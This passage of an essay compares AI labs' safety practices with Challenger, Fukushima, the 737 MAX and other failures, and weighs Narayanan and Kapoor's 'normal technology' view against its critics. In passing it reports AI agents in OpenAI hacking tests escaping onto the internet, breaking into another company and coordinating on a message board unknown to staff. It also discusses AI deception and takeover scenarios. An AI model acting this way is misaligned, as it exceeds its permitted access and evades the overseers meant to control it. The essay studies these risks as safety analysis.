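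If the fear is real, the labs' decision to proceed is more deliberate than NASA's was. Normalization could still play a part, because people who discuss double-digit estimates of the chance of disaster at work may stop finding them shocking. But NASA departed from its own standard that hot gas should never touch the O-rings, whereas no AI lab has ever had an agreed limit on the chance of catastrophe.

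### No failure rate to calculate

TEPCO had a count of past earthquakes and a tsunami model, and NASA had the failure record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that a well-founded probability needs either similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. They say neither exists for AI catastrophe.

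Engineers can, however, look for dangers without estimating their probability. Kroll and colleagues recommend studying whether STAMP, a method from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, can work for AI. Analysts using STAMP map which people and components control each part of a system and what information they get back, then search for routes to a dangerous state. Someone examining OpenAI's hacking tests this way could have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed while no monitor was running, without needing to know how often sandboxes fail.

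AI systems also change much faster than the earlier technologies. The shuttle's booster joint kept the same basic design for 24 flights, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737. A clean record for one AI model is weaker evidence that the next is safe. Barkett and colleagues think each uneventful release nevertheless makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next one. They want developers to produce new evidence of safety for every generation.

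### Publicity, rivals and recovery

TEPCO kept its tsunami estimate from the regulator, while leading AI labs warn the public about their own products. Barkett and colleagues accept this difference, and add that safety commentary is part of some labs' commercial identity. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, saying that the industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Other critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. That motive is plausible, but it does not show whether the warnings are true.

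Public warnings about extinction also do little to help staff deal with a specific fault, and a company that acknowledges a danger in general can still discount particular evidence of it. OpenAI had published a framework for severe AI risks years before July 2026, but the people repairing its internal service that month did not know about the agents' message board.

AI labs compete with one another, but Boeing also competed with Airbus, so the difference is one of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that garment, meatpacking, mining and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. They also note that Waymo, a cautious developer of driverless cars, did better than its more aggressive rival Cruise. But a car crash is easy to trace to the car's maker. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media is a counterexample, partly because its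 harms are much harder to trace.

They see little reason for countries to compete by weakening rules against AI accidents, because a country with weak rules would mostly harm itself. That is true of a faulty medical program in a local hospital, but agents that escape onto the internet can do damage anywhere, and a national regulator cannot stop a foreign lab from training them.

The most important difference is that no one may be able to learn from the worst AI failure. NASA redesigned the booster joint after losing Challenger, and the 737 MAX crashes led to a new law. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might leave nothing to recover and no clear cause to study. A clean record can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction either, because anyone alive to check it will find that humanity has survived, however high the risk was. Labs can therefore learn only from smaller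 failures, so investigating near misses is more important for them than it was for NASA.

### The same conditions in the labs

Barkett and colleagues argue that despite these differences, AI labs work under the conditions that preceded Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes. Competition makes safety work look like delay. Developers take good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety. Safety staff and the people who approve releases work with different information. The labs write, run and enforce most of the checks on themselves, and the expertise outsiders would need to check them develops mainly inside the labs.

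Safe outcomes, lost information and a reversed burden of proof all contributed to the loss of Challenger, so it overstates the contrast to claim that the labs' position is worse because mechanisms that "appeared singly" in the earlier organizations now operate together. A better reason for concern is that the labs, mostly little more than a decade old, have no mature standards to depart from.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their cases for the quality of the records, so the cases can't show how often the same conditions end in disaster. They also acknowledge that a complete record of drift exists only after a failure, and that the departures of safety researchers and the labs' revised policies could also be signs that the labs are learning. They add that faults in AI are harder to recognize than a burnt O-ring, and that they have treated companies and governments too much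 alike.

The Hugging Face incident provides some of the missing evidence, though from only one company. Barkett and colleagues cite it when discussing false assurance, but it better supports their point about divided information.

Kroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They reject talk of existential risk as a distraction from harms people already suffer, and they do not think AI is so unusual that engineers must reinvent safety for it. They draw six lessons from earlier failures.

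| Lesson | Earlier example | Form it takes in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations underestimate risk | Three Mile Island, where knowledge about maintenance was scattered | Treating test scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers without a veto |
| Constant haste uses up safety margins | USS Scorpion, a submarine lost after the Navy cut back its overhaul | The idea of an "AI race" |
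| Staff hold back bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sidelining research on harms |
| Safe parts do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Relying on filters around a model |
| Blame falls on operators | The pilots of Air France 447 | Making a "human in the loop" responsible |

Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test and found that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank's bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank. Like the tsunami hazard at TEPCO, this hazard had been documented beforehand, and it did not depend on new technology.

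Most of their AI examples come from consumer products and medical software, so they are weaker evidence about frontier labs. Their examples also include a success in the technology industry, where companies such as Google set limits in advance on how unreliable a service may become and delay new features when it exceeds them. Managers can override the limit, but they must then hold a formal review. This works partly because outages are common, easy to measure and expensive for the company. An AI catastrophe would also be expensive, but it would be rare and hard to measure, and most of the cost would fall on people outside the lab.

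### The case for discounting AI catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should not use estimates of AI risk in cost-benefit calculations at all. Personal guesses about the risk can differ by orders of magnitude, and the effects of restricting AI are just as uncertain. Restrictions might even increase the danger by concentrating the technology in a few companies, where one fault could affect everyone. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, giving a 10% estimate little weight is not discounting a documented hazard, because the estimate had no basis.

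They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation can't remove the uncertainty about what people will do.

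Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk may be zero because of how organizations adopt technology. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so. They reply that if a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, it would be sent back to the workshop long before anyone trusted it with something important. An AI might pretend to behave until it had more power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's inner workings and use other AI systems to detect deception.

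So they prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source. Hospitals and power grids need stronger computer security, and companies that make synthetic DNA need to screen orders. These measures would help against terrorists and criminals even if no AI escaped control. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) also worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others than about AI acting alone.

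Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, goes further and says that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI or whether it is possible. He still calls OpenAI's hacking tests reckless and negligent, and wants the government to intervene. So someone can dismiss the risk of extinction and still conclude that a lab discounted a documented hazard. Newport's claim that superintelligence is many innovations away is harder to assess. A reader replied that the leading models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, in early 2026 but had since solved it.

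### The exchange with their critics

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*) agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI had so far affected jobs slowly, as a normal technology would. He disagreed with them about danger, because new models can have harmful abilities that even their developers did not expect, and he thought this could justify "extraordinary" limits on what companies release.

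In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that a measure needs stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They pointed out that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. They thought limits on AI would buy only months, because freely available models were only months behind the best ones. They conceded that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk and that governments had done little to protect them.

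This is a strong argument against banning models because criminals might misuse them, but a much weaker one against rules for a lab's own tests. When a lab's agents break into another company, the lab is directly responsible, and requiring it to monitor them takes nothing away from the public. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario has one ending in which AI kills nearly everyone, objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's whole approach. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that society can set "speculative" risks aside and that people can control advanced AI without first giving it the right aims. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find, partly because containing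 a superintelligence would mean concentrating control over AI, whereas resilience requires spreading it.

In 2008 some seismologists doubted that a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima at all, so the risk was speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. Research might have settled the question, as it did for the asteroid, but the earthquake came first. Calling a risk speculative is therefore a poor reason to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience is a much better guide, since it would have favoured watertight doors whatever the seismologists concluded.

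The comparison with doors is limited because AI agents, unlike water, can look for another way past a barrier. The AI Futures Project's objection matters here, since OpenAI's agents were back on the internet less than two days after the July repair.
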